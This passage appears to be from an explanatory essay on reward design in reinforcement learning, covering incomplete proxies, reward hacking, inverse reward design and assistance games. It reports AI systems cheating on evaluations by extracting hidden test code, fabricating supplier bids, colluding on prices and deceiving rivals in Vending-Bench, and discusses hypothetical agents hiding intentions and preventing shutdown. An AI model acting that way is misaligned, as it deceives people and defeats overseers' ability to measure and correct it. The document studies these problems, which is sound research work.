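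Here the advice came from people, but the mechanism differed from the one in NetHack. The users' ratings themselves sometimes favoured agreeable answers, so the new reward only had to shift the balance between the rewards, without teaching the model a skill for exploiting another one. The update also changed the model's use of memory and recent data, and OpenAI says only that each change "may have played a part".

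Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because its formal tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it. Three days after the release, OpenAI began withdrawing the model. The experts' subjective impression was a better warning than the measurements.

A reward can also affect behaviour outside the setting where its designers applied it. In 2026, OpenAI traced a surge in goblin mentions in ChatGPT's answers to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality. According to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, one reward scored answers that mentioned such creatures higher than otherwise similar answers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and the habit spread to other modes through later training. OpenAI's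 *Where the goblins came from* says the company removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause.

Adding up rewards can cause problems even when each one measures something useful. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) trained a small language model to answer questions by searching for information. The model's five-part reward rose for 1,302 training steps while its answers became less accurate. Making the reward depend on whether the answer was correct fixed the problem.

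A simplified calculation shows why it helps to reward search behaviour only when the answer is correct. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and good search behaviour earns up to 1 more. Policy A is correct 60% of the time and averages 0.5 for behaviour, while policy B is correct 40% of the time and averages 0.9. If the two rewards are added, B scores higher, with 1.3 against 1.1. If behaviour counts only when the answer is correct, and its average score is the same for correct and incorrect answers, A earns 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 and B earns 0.4 × 1.9 = 0.76, so the more accurate policy scores higher.

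This remedy is much less useful when the objective reward is sparse. If the NetHack adviser's rewards had counted only in games where the agent reached the Oracle, an untrained agent would have received no advice.

Combining rewards can also prevent failures. Verma found that training collapsed when the reward measured only how closely answers matched the reference answers, but not when the reward had several parts. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) added rewards to stop two ways models broke the required format when answering medical questions. Both became less common, and the models' accuracy remained good. However, the models and samples were small, and the researchers already knew which two faults to prevent, whereas nobody had anticipated the hallucination trick.

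*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that a model may learn to exploit each reward added to guide it. That fits the goblins, but in NetHack the agent exploited the original task reward. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) is closer to the NetHack case. It tested language models in simple grid worlds, where they exploited rewards and further reinforcement learning did not correct this. The paper attributes the exploitation to capable models optimising proxy objectives. If this is right, anything that makes an agent more capable, whether advice or something else, can expose flaws in its reward.

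### Whether human experts would have the same effect

Klissarov and colleagues did not test a human adviser, but a human's advice could lead to the same kind of cheating. Any good NetHack player would recommend killing weak monsters, eating regularly and staying alive, and an agent that learned these skills could use them to cheat too.

The effect of wording is harder to generalize to human players. Small changes in a prompt often change a language model's answers, but it is unclear whether using "message" instead of "description" would affect an experienced player. Differences between people might matter more. A player who enjoys exploring and one who prefers to build up a strong hero could give equally sensible advice, yet their preferences may well differ more than those produced by the two prompts.

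Human advice would also be much scarcer. At ten seconds per comparison, 500,000 comparisons would take one person nearly 1,400 hours. With fewer comparisons, the learned reward would probably be less accurate, and the agent might not become skilled enough to find either the trick or the real Oracle.

Unlike the language model, which saw only two messages at a time, people can watch the whole game. An expert who saw the hero eat a yellow mold and then stand still beside a monster would soon realise something was wrong. But ranking that behaviour lower in the next set of comparisons would do very little to offset a task reward of 500, so the expert would have to tell the engineers to correct the Oracle check.

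## What a sparse objective reward leaves out

A measured outcome usually covers only a few of the things people care about, and an agent that pursues it may sacrifice the others. Designers may still prefer to have the agent learn from measured outcomes alone, because expert advice can mislead it in many ways. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that learning this way is how AI systems will surpass human experts.

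### The case for measured outcomes

Silver and Sutton object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert judges an agent's action, such as health advice or a proposed experiment, before anyone has seen its consequences. An agent trained on these judgements can't discover strategies that the expert fails to appreciate, because the expert marks them down every time. Silver and Sutton call this an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance.

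They also argue from history. An agent trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits, and one trained on answers from 300 years ago would have used Newton's laws. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making predictions and testing them against the world, which an agent that only imitates experts cannot do.

An alternative to having experts judge plans is a *grounded reward*, a signal that comes from the environment. A language tutor could learn from its students' exam results, and an agent that designs materials could learn from measurements of strength. People can also supply grounded rewards if they report on consequences. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can judge its taste better than an expert who has only read the recipe. Such a report is based on a result rather than a plan, but it is still a person's judgement,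 so it is not strictly an objective reward.

The best evidence for this view comes from games. DeepMind's original AlphaGo first learned Go from the games of strong human players. *Mastering the Game of Go Without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and played against itself. Its reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and Sutton add that a later program of the same kind, AlphaZero, found new strategies that changed how people play chess and Go.

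AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs, and the results of those checks let it improve beyond what it had learned from the human proofs.

In Go, however, only winning matters. A program gains nothing by winning by forty points instead of half a point, so it can safely give up points to make the win more certain. The reward is sparse, with one result per game, but it is complete. As with Dota, self-play also provides plenty of wins from the start. Silver and Sutton accept that agents like AlphaZero did not make the leap from such closed problems to open-ended ones with "a plurality of seemingly ill-defined rewards".

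### The argument from unmeasured goods

The case against relying on a measured outcome has three premises:

1. The objective reward measures only some of the things that an agent's actions affect.
2. If the agent can raise the reward by sacrificing something unmeasured, training favours a policy that does so.
3. The true objective includes some of these unmeasured things.

Training can therefore lead the agent to give up things people wanted. This doesn't necessarily leave people worse off, because the gains may outweigh the losses.

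The second premise also depends on the environment. Sometimes the agent can raise the reward only by protecting something nobody measures. A medical agent rewarded for its patients' survival over twenty years has to keep them reasonably healthy, even if no one records their health during that time. But it could still make them miserable if that lengthened their lives.

### A theorem about incomplete objectives

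In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when the losses must eventually outweigh the gains. Their model describes the state of the world with L numbers, called *attributes*, each measuring something people care about. People's satisfaction, or *utility*, rises with every attribute, but resources are limited, so beyond a certain point one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a minimum.

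The designers give a robot a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes. The robot then gradually changes the world until the proxy reaches its maximum.

By Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state, every unmeasured attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the robot could lower an unmeasured attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise a measured one. This would increase the proxy, so the state would not be final.

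Suppose people have 10 units of a resource to divide among three goods, and each good is worth the square root of the amount it receives. An even split gives a total value of 3 × √(10/3), or 5.48. If the reward covers only the first good, the robot ends up giving it all 10 units, for a total of √10, or 3.16. If the reward covers two goods, the robot ends up splitting the units evenly between them, for a total of 2 × √5, or 4.47.

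The damage does not appear immediately if some of the resource starts out unused. The table tracks a robot that starts with one unit in each good and seven unused, and is rewarded only for the first good.

| Stage | Units in each good | Reward | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| The robot uses the idle units | 8, 1, 1 | 2.83 | 4.83 |
| It takes half of what the other goods have | 9, 0.5, 0.5 | 3.00 | 4.41 |
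| It takes the rest | 10, 0, 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

For most of the time, the reward and the total value rise together, and the results look good at the second stage. The last two steps raise the reward by only 0.33 but reduce the total value by 1.67. People still end up slightly better off than they began, so an incomplete reward does not always cause a net loss.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. It has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, so utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality. The site then raises both of these to 7.07 and lets the other two fall to zero,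 which gives a utility of 14.1.

If the site starts with a simple chronological feed that scores 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, its utility is 16. As the site shifts resources evenly towards what it is rewarded for, utility rises to 20 and then falls to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall for every pair of attributes they tried as a proxy.

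### How bad the loss can become

In the example with three goods, the total value can't fall below 3.16, because a good that receives nothing is worth zero. Theorem 2 covers cases where an unmeasured attribute can become much worse than that. For any level of utility, the robot eventually pushes utility below that level if an unmeasured attribute's minimum is low enough.

The theorem requires that for any level of utility, the possible states at or above it form a *compact* set. Roughly, this means that if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than that level. The condition holds, for instance, if three things are true:

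- Each extra unit of resource spent on an attribute adds less utility than the one before, and eventually almost none.
- The utilities of the attributes add up, and so do their costs.
- The cost of raising an attribute by one unit never falls towards zero.

Suppose a robot's reward measures only one of two attributes. Each attribute has a utility of −e^(−x) at level x, and their levels can sum to at most zero. With both at zero, total utility is −2. If the robot raises the measured attribute to 5 and lowers the other to −5, the total falls to about −148. At 10 and −10, it is about −22,000. In both cases, the measured attribute's own utility rises by less than 1.

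The result depends on diminishing returns. If the three goods in the first example were perfect substitutes, with each unit worth 1 in any of them, every division of the 10 units would be worth 10. The robot would still move all the units out of the unmeasured goods, but the total value would not fall.

The model also makes the strong assumption that attributes compete for resources, so the robot can always convert a little of an unmeasured attribute into a measured one. In practice, some attributes support each other, as when a shop earns more by treating customers well. A robot rewarded for profit then has reason to treat customers well, up to the point where treating them better would cost more than it brings in.

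The theorem also describes where the robot ends up if it optimises as far as possible, but not how long this takes. An agent that stops early may do only good, as in the second row of the table. If the reward is sparse, the agent may never find it, so the flaw stays hidden, as happened with the NetHack agents trained on the Oracle reward alone.

Finally, the model applies to any fixed proxy that leaves something out. A reward based on expert advice can be just as incomplete if the experts overlook something.

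### Rare rewards and incomplete rewards

A reward can be rare without being incomplete, and incomplete without being rare.

| | Covers everything people want | Leaves something out |
|---|---|---|
| **Rare** | Winning a game of Go | Surviving for five years after a medical treatment |
| **Frequent** | Keeping a pole upright, scored at every moment | Each minute that a user spends watching videos |

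Learning slowly because a reward is rare is a different problem from learning the wrong thing because a reward is incomplete, and solving either one need not help with the other. If a video site rewarded its software for every second of viewing instead of every minute, the software would learn faster, but its reward would still not depend on whether people were glad they had watched.

Objective rewards are often both sparse and incomplete because designers who want to avoid human judgement need outcomes that anyone can verify. These tend to be final results, such as an exam grade, a patient's survival or the money in an account at the end of the year. The same requirement excludes dignity, honesty and the well-being of a community, which are hard to measure at any time.

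A reward for success alone also can't distinguish between different ways of succeeding. Suppose people care about ten yes-or-no features of a run, including whether it succeeded and whether the agent told the truth. These features have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure is the same for all 512 combinations that include success.

Long gaps between rewards make this worse because the agent takes more actions between rewards that could have side effects. Designers also have fewer successes to inspect, so they have fewer chances to notice when the agent succeeds in an unacceptable way.

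Expert advice can fill some of these gaps. An expert who watches the agent can object to a lie on the day it happens, even if the lie never affects the final result. Designers who drop expert judgement to avoid its biases may lose their only information about what the reward leaves out.

### Whether a single number is enough

A related dispute concerns *scalar* rewards, which combine everything the agent should pursue into one number. In 2021, Silver, Sutton and two colleagues proposed in *Reward Is Enough* that intelligence and its various abilities can emerge from maximising a reward. Silver and Sutton argued in a later essay that this is possible because achieving even a simple goal in a complex environment may require a wide variety of skills.

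This claim is about what an agent can learn to do, so it could be true even if the agent used its skills in ways nobody wanted. Silver and Sutton themselves write that a single measured signal seems, on the surface, unsuitable for a general-purpose system that must serve whatever goals its users have.

A reward can be a single number without leaving anything out, though. In the example with three goods, an agent that maximised the sum of the square roots would choose the even split, and that sum is a single number. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also represent everything people want as a single utility. Their theorem is about missing attributes, so it is not an argument against scalar rewards as such.

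A better objection is that the formula has to be right as well as the list of things it includes. Suppose an engineer measures all three goods and sets the reward to

1.01a + b + c

where a, b and c are the amounts. The agent gives all 10 units to the first good, because each unit earns slightly more there. The total value is 3.16, the same as if the engineer had measured only one good. To avoid this, the engineer would have to know that extra units of each good are worth less and less, and how quickly. People may not know this about their own preferences, and they may disagree with each other.

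Combining the goods into one number also discards information. The divisions (9, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 9) both have a total value of 4. If people later decide that the first good should count double, the first division is worth 7 and the second is still worth 4. An agent that kept the three amounts could recalculate at once, but one that recorded only the totals would have to learn again. This is a good reason to store several measurements separately, although the agent still needs some way of ranking the combinations to choose an action.

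### Changing the reward during training

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies within their model. One is to forbid the robot from changing any unmeasured attribute. In the example with idle units, the robot would then stop at (8, 1, 1), the best stage in the table. They acknowledge that this is hard in practice, because the robot would have to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things.

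The other approach is to keep updating the proxy. At regular intervals, people check the state of the world and reward the attributes where more resources would add the most utility. From (8, 1, 1), they would reward the second and third goods, which are scarce. The robot would then move units from the first good to the other two, and total value would rise from 4.83 towards the 5.48 of an even split.

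Theorem 3 guarantees an improvement from each small step of this kind if the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it lowers an unmeasured attribute only as far as it needs to for the sake of a measured one. Without this assumption, the robot might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. People also have to know how every attribute is doing, respond quickly compared with the speed at which the robot changes the world, and remain able to change its proxy. (*Inverse reward design* takes another approach, in which the agent treats the reward it was given only as evidence of what the designers wanted.)

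Silver and Sutton's own answer to misaligned rewards is similar, with a neural network that would choose and combine measurements to suit the user's goal. If a user wanted to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user would also say how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward accordingly. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation at two levels, with the user's feedback as the overall goal and the measurements as the means of pursuing it, so a small amount of feedback could guide a large amount of learning.

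They think this would prevent the imagined disaster in which an AI system told to make paperclips uses up the whole planet, because people would show concern long before that and the reward would change. They compare this to how people adjust the goals they set for each other when they notice someone gaming the system, and concede that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

### Byrnes's objections

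Steven Byrnes, who researches how to align reinforcement learning agents, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future AI will probably learn mainly from experience. But in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) argues that their plan for controlling it would fail.

He begins with the individual measurements, all of which an agent could exploit. If the reward depends on a fitness tracker's step count, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it depends on a Spanish exam, the agent could bribe or threaten the examiner. A sufficiently powerful agent might also force the user to exercise and prevent anyone from switching it off.

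User feedback is another measurement, so it has the same weakness. An agent rewarded for signs of happiness could pressure people into showing them. Byrnes quotes a podcast in which Silver suggested using signals of distress and happiness, but added "I don't want to claim that we have the answers". Byrnes replies that nothing in the proposal points towards a solution.

Byrnes then considers the two-level version. Suppose the network can combine 100 measurements in any proportion. If the resulting set of possible rewards is what he calls a "100-dimensional snake pit", where every combination leads a powerful agent to behave dangerously, choosing skilfully among them doesn't help.

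This argument is incomplete. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, too, every fixed proxy can eventually lead to disaster, but people can gain at every step if they keep switching proxies, using each one while it helps and leaving it before the damage begins. For the snake pit to be fatal, the agent must also be able to stop people from switching, or do irreversible harm before they react.

Developers who see an agent misbehave now turn it off, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to work for some time, but to fail once an agent plans well enough to treat the developers' intervention as one more obstacle. Such an agent might hide its intentions until nobody could correct it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also note that their remedy requires the robot not to interfere with people's ability to adjust its proxy.

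The disagreement is therefore largely about how capable the agent is. Silver and Sutton's proposal seems reasonable for a fitness app that can only send messages, since the user can ignore or correct the app. But for an agent that could take control of its own reward, the proposal assumes that the hardest part of the problem is already solved.

Byrnes considers giving the agent only short-term goals, such as improving the user's fitness over the next hour. This would reduce the incentive to seize control, but it would also give up the long-term planning that makes such agents attractive. He thinks a safe reward function probably exists, but that nobody yet knows how to write one. His argument is based on hypothetical agents rather than experiments, so it gives little indication of when developers' corrections would stop working.

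### A test score that depends on how cheating counts

Recent tests of language models show how much a measured outcome can leave out. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models software tasks and estimates a *time horizon*, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

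GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

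| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It normally counts cheating as failure, which gives the lowest estimate. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that affect the estimate most, which is why the confidence interval in the middle row is very wide.

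The 24-fold difference between the lowest and highest estimates shows that a task's outcome was not enough to tell whether the model had done what the testers wanted. Someone had to decide what counted as cheating and look for it. The difference does not mean that nearly all of the model's successes were fraudulent, because a few long tasks can change the estimate greatly. METR believes that how often a model cheats can also depend on the wording of prompts and task instructions.

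### Businesses scored by their bank balance

Vending-Bench 2, a test from Andon Labs, comes closer to an open-ended environment with a sparse objective reward. A language model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices, negotiating with suppliers and handling refunds. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the main score is the model's balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. TechFeed reports that each run involves 3,000 to 6,000 messages. A lie in one of those messages affects the score only if it changes the final balance.

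Models have improved quickly on this measure. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 started with $500 and finished with an average of just over $8,000, Futurism reported. Claude Opus 5 later set a record of $11,182, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) notes that it made up supplier bids during the test.

In another version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a round in which all the models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it lowered its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent of its 65-cent margin to undercut them.

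Both parts of this plan conflict with what people usually want from a business. The agreement would have made customers pay more, and breaking it meant deceiving the other sellers. The bank balance reflects the higher prices and the deception only through their effect on profit.

Press reports disagree about how that round ended. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives $11,182 as Opus 5's average in the competition. TechFeed says that figure comes from the version in which each model runs its business alone, and that Sol won the competition with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000. TechFeed's account is more detailed, but it summarizes another outlet's article. In either case, readers can't tell from a final balance how much of the money came from deception.

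Other results suggest that a high score does not require deception. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 without using its rival's tactics of lying to suppliers and refusing refunds. Altman has an obvious interest in the comparison, although he cited Andon Labs' results.

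Related models scored the same way can also behave very differently. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 returned to deceptive negotiating tactics that Opus 4.8 had largely abandoned. Fable 5 falsely told one supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. In a separate set of business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. The aim was still to make money, so the differences between models must come largely from their earlier training.

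### Behaviour in a test and the effects of training

These tests show what models do when someone asks them to pursue a measured outcome, but not what they learn when that outcome is their reward. In Vending-Bench, the bank balance is a score, and the instructions tell the model to do whatever it takes to maximise it, but the model does not receive the balance as a training reward during the run.

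*Steve Byrnes's Shortform* makes this distinction about o3, an earlier OpenAI model that users had caught lying and cheating. Many people called this "reward hacking", which means earning a high training reward in a way the designers did not want. Byrnes points out that the examples came from ordinary use, where there is no training reward to earn. The model might have learned to cheat because cheating had earned reward in training, but the examples alone could not establish that.

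The same caution applies to the tests from 2026. A model might invent supplier bids because training rewarded something similar, because it imitates ruthless negotiators in its training text, or because it takes the instructions literally. It might also recognise that the business is simulated and no real supplier can be harmed. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a lot about its test environment.

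The NetHack agents that hallucinated the Oracle are better evidence on this point, because they learned to do so while training on the flawed reward. For business agents, researchers could train two copies of the same model with the bank balance as the reward, penalise only one for lying, and compare how honestly they run a kind of business that neither has seen before. But someone would have to recognise the lies to penalise them.

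## Treating advice and rewards as evidence about the true objective

An agent can stay uncertain about the true objective and treat both the reward function and expert advice as evidence about it. This is meant to keep the agent from inheriting the experts' mistakes or neglecting whatever the measured reward leaves out. How well it works depends on what the agent assumes about the people who supply the evidence, and the agent can seldom check those assumptions when rewards are sparse.

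### Two possible objectives and one fallible expert

The car in the earlier example earns 10 for a safe trip, −50 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. If it crashes on one trip in ten, driving has an expected return of 4. But the agent might suspect that its designers chose the wrong penalty and really regard a crash as −200. In that case, driving would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11.

The agent starts out treating −50 and −200 as equally likely to be the true penalty. Its first evidence is the reward function. Suppose designers who mean −50 write it 90% of the time, and designers who mean −200 but haven't thought about it for long write −50 in 10% of cases. A written penalty of −50 then makes the odds 9 to 1 in favour of −50. Driving has an expected return of 4 if the true penalty is −50 and −11 if it is −200. Its overall expected return is therefore 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 11 = 2.5, so the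 agent drives.

The second clue comes from an expert who recommends staying parked. If the expert recommends the right choice 80% of the time, this advice is four times as likely under −200 as under −50. The odds in favor of −50 drop to 2.25 to 1 and driving is worth −0.6, so the agent stays parked. If the expert is right only 70% of the time, the odds drop only to 3.9 to 1 and driving is worth 0.9, so the agent drives.

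Uncertainty also gives the agent a reason to ask questions. After hearing the 80% expert, it would gain 2.8 on average from a definite answer about the penalty, because there is a 69% chance that the answer would allow it to drive.

This reasoning assumes that the expert is 80% reliable. Suppose instead that the expert dislikes risk and recommends staying parked 80% of the time, whatever the designers want. Then the advice is no evidence about the penalty, and the agent should drive. If the agent still assumes the expert is 80% reliable, it wrongly stays parked. Driving wouldn't correct the mistake, because the results would show how often the car crashes but not how much the designers mind a crash.

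A realistic model of an expert would need more detail, including what the expert can see and whether they are judging means or ends.

### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply this reasoning to the reward function. Their robot assumes that its designers had a particular training environment in mind, and that they were more likely to choose a proxy reward if it would work well there:

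P(proxy | true objective) ∝ exp(β × true return in training)

The true return in training is how well the robot behaves in the training environment when it follows the proxy, as scored by the true objective. The parameter β measures how good the designers are at writing rewards. At β = 0 they choose the proxy at random, so it provides no evidence about the true objective.

Suppose a robot can cross a lawn or go round it on a dirt path. The path is worth 8. The shortcut is worth 9 if the designers don't mind the robot driving on grass, and 5 if they do. The designers choose a proxy that sends it along the path. With β = 1 and just these two options, they would make this choice 95% of the time if they mind and 27% of the time if they don't. Starting from even odds, the robot updates to a 78% probability that they mind.

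Suppose the robot later encounters lava, which was not on the training map. The designers would have chosen the same proxy whether lava was deadly or harmless, so the robot can't infer anything about lava from the proxy. A robot that treated the proxy as the true objective might drive into the lava.

The robot also has to act while uncertain about the objective, and averaging over the possible objectives can hide a danger. If lava is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, its average value is 0, and the robot treats it as harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot judge each route by its lowest value under any objective it considered possible, though they acknowledge that such a robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The robot's choice also depends on what counts as zero. If designers measure everything relative to one of two actions, the robot picks that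 action unless the other is better under every possible objective.

In tests on small grid maps, the robot trained on dirt and grass, and the researchers then added lava to 5% of the map. The robot entered the lava less often than one that took the proxy literally. In a harder version, it had no lava detector and received 50 numerical readings for each square. It still did well if the designers had based the proxy directly on the readings. Every method did much worse if the proxy relied on a program that classified each square as one of the familiar terrains, because the program sometimes mistook lava for the target.

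No human designers took part. The researchers assumed that designers make random errors and left systematic errors to future work. The robot needs a list of possible objectives that includes something close to the true one.

The most important assumption of inverse reward design is that the proxy reward works in training. In the five-room corridor with γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 for each step right makes the agent pace back and forth without taking the treasure. Inverse reward design would treat the pacing as evidence of what the designers wanted. It can protect an agent from surprises in a new environment, but not from a mistake already present in training. Designers could notice such a mistake if agents without advice often reached the treasure. When the reward is so sparse that those agents hardly ever reach it either, another run with zero reward gives designers little sign that the advice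 is at fault.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) had already proposed a more general approach, now usually called an *assistance game*. A person and an agent act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. Both know the prior probability of each possible function, and each sees what the other does. Both therefore benefit when the person teaches the agent and the agent learns what the person wants.

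The best way for a person to act can therefore change when an assistant is watching. Somebody building a wall alone might lay the whole bottom row first. With an assistant watching, it may be better to start with one full-height column, so that the assistant can see how high to build.

The assistant can interpret the column this way only if it knows how the person builds. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what the assistant learns from an action depends on the person's entire policy, including what they would have done with a different goal. If the person always lays the bottom row first, for example, a single tall column might be a chimney.

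Assistance games are also hard to solve. A complete plan specifies the person's action for every possible objective and the assistant's response to every action. With 20 objectives, and ten actions each for the person and the assistant, there are 10²⁰ × 10¹⁰ = 10³⁰ such plans. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents an exponentially faster method that also allows for people who are not perfectly rational.

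*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms that provably learn to play well over many rounds. As the number of rounds grows, the average reward of the person and the assistant approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed plan would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely held belief in computer science is false. Ignoring logarithms, the average shortfall from the 63% falls with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds, or 100 times as many if the person and the assistant agree on a code beforehand.

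These guarantees require the expert to follow a learning algorithm designed for the game and to have objectives that don't depend on what the assistant does. They also assume that the assistant sees the reward after every round. If that reward were nearly always zero, the assistant would have little evidence of whether it had understood the expert.

### An assistance game in Minecraft

Early experiments used small grids with about ten or fewer possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) instead used Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. An assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The reward is 1 for each block correctly placed or removed and −1 for each incorrect placement or removal.

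PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The paper's method, AssistanceZero, trains a neural network to predict the goal and the person's next actions, and uses these predictions to plan. The table shows the results with a simulated person.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
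|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO with extra training signals | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

One of the extra signals rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant could then earn more reward by stopping the person from building.

The way the person was simulated mattered a great deal. Models based on the assumption that people play nearly optimally finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Models that only imitated recorded players were too slow. The best models combined imitation with planning and built at close to human speed.

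The trained assistant significantly reduced the number of actions real people needed. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. If a player removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant often removed the others like them. This is good evidence that an agent can infer complicated goals from behaviour, though Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their assistant with one trained on human comparisons.

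The building experiment is weaker evidence about sparse rewards and subjective advice. The training program knew the plan and scored every block. The researchers also showed the plan to the players they recorded, so they knew the goal behind every action and could use it to check their model of a person. They couldn't do the same with a NetHack expert, because they would have no plan of the true objective to show the expert before recording the advice.

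### Telling goals from mistakes

If we don't know a person's goal, we can't separate what they want from their mistakes by observing behaviour alone. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all the person's biases and false beliefs. An observer sees only the resulting policy, and many different combinations of reward function and planner produce the same policy.

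Take a NetHack player who always leaves armour on the floor. The table shows some of the explanations that fit everything this player does.

| What the player wants | How the player chooses |
|---|---|
| To win | Sensibly, except for a false belief that armour is useless |
| To win without armour | Sensibly |
| Nothing | By fixed habits that have no connection with any goal |
| To do exactly what the player does | Perfectly |
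| To avoid doing what the player does | By always picking the worst action |
| To lose | By doing the opposite of what would help |

Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer already knows the person's policy perfectly, so more observation would not help. They also cite an earlier result about agents that don't know which reward function is right. Whatever such an agent does, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

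When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Any such program can also produce the player's policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that policy. The explanations in which the player wants nothing, or wants exactly what they do, are only a few lines longer than that description, so they are among the simplest. The explanation that the player wants to lose is about as simple as the one that they want to win, because the program only has to reverse two signs.

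The sensible explanation is probably longer because it has to include the person's biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The paper argues for this but does not prove it. Its results also depend on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation is a single character.

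People still manage to judge one another's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people share *normative assumptions*, or beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Designers have to build such assumptions into an agent. Inverse reward design does this through β, and assistance games through their model of the person.

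An objective reward can provide some of the missing information. If agents that wear armour win more often, leaving it on the floor is a poor way to win. Detecting a difference between win rates of 2% and 4% would take more than a thousand games with armour and as many without it. The result still wouldn't show whether the player was wrong about armour or wanted something other than a win. The designers could ask the player, but they would have to assume that the player answers honestly and understands their own reasons.

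### Agents that steer what they learn

Asking creates a different problem if the agent can choose whom to ask. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, consider a child who asks one parent for career advice and adopts the answer as a goal. If the answer is "banker", the child can easily earn a reward of 10. If it is "doctor", the child can earn only 1. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish three kinds of learning process:

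- A process is *riggable* if the agent's actions can change which reward function it should expect to learn.
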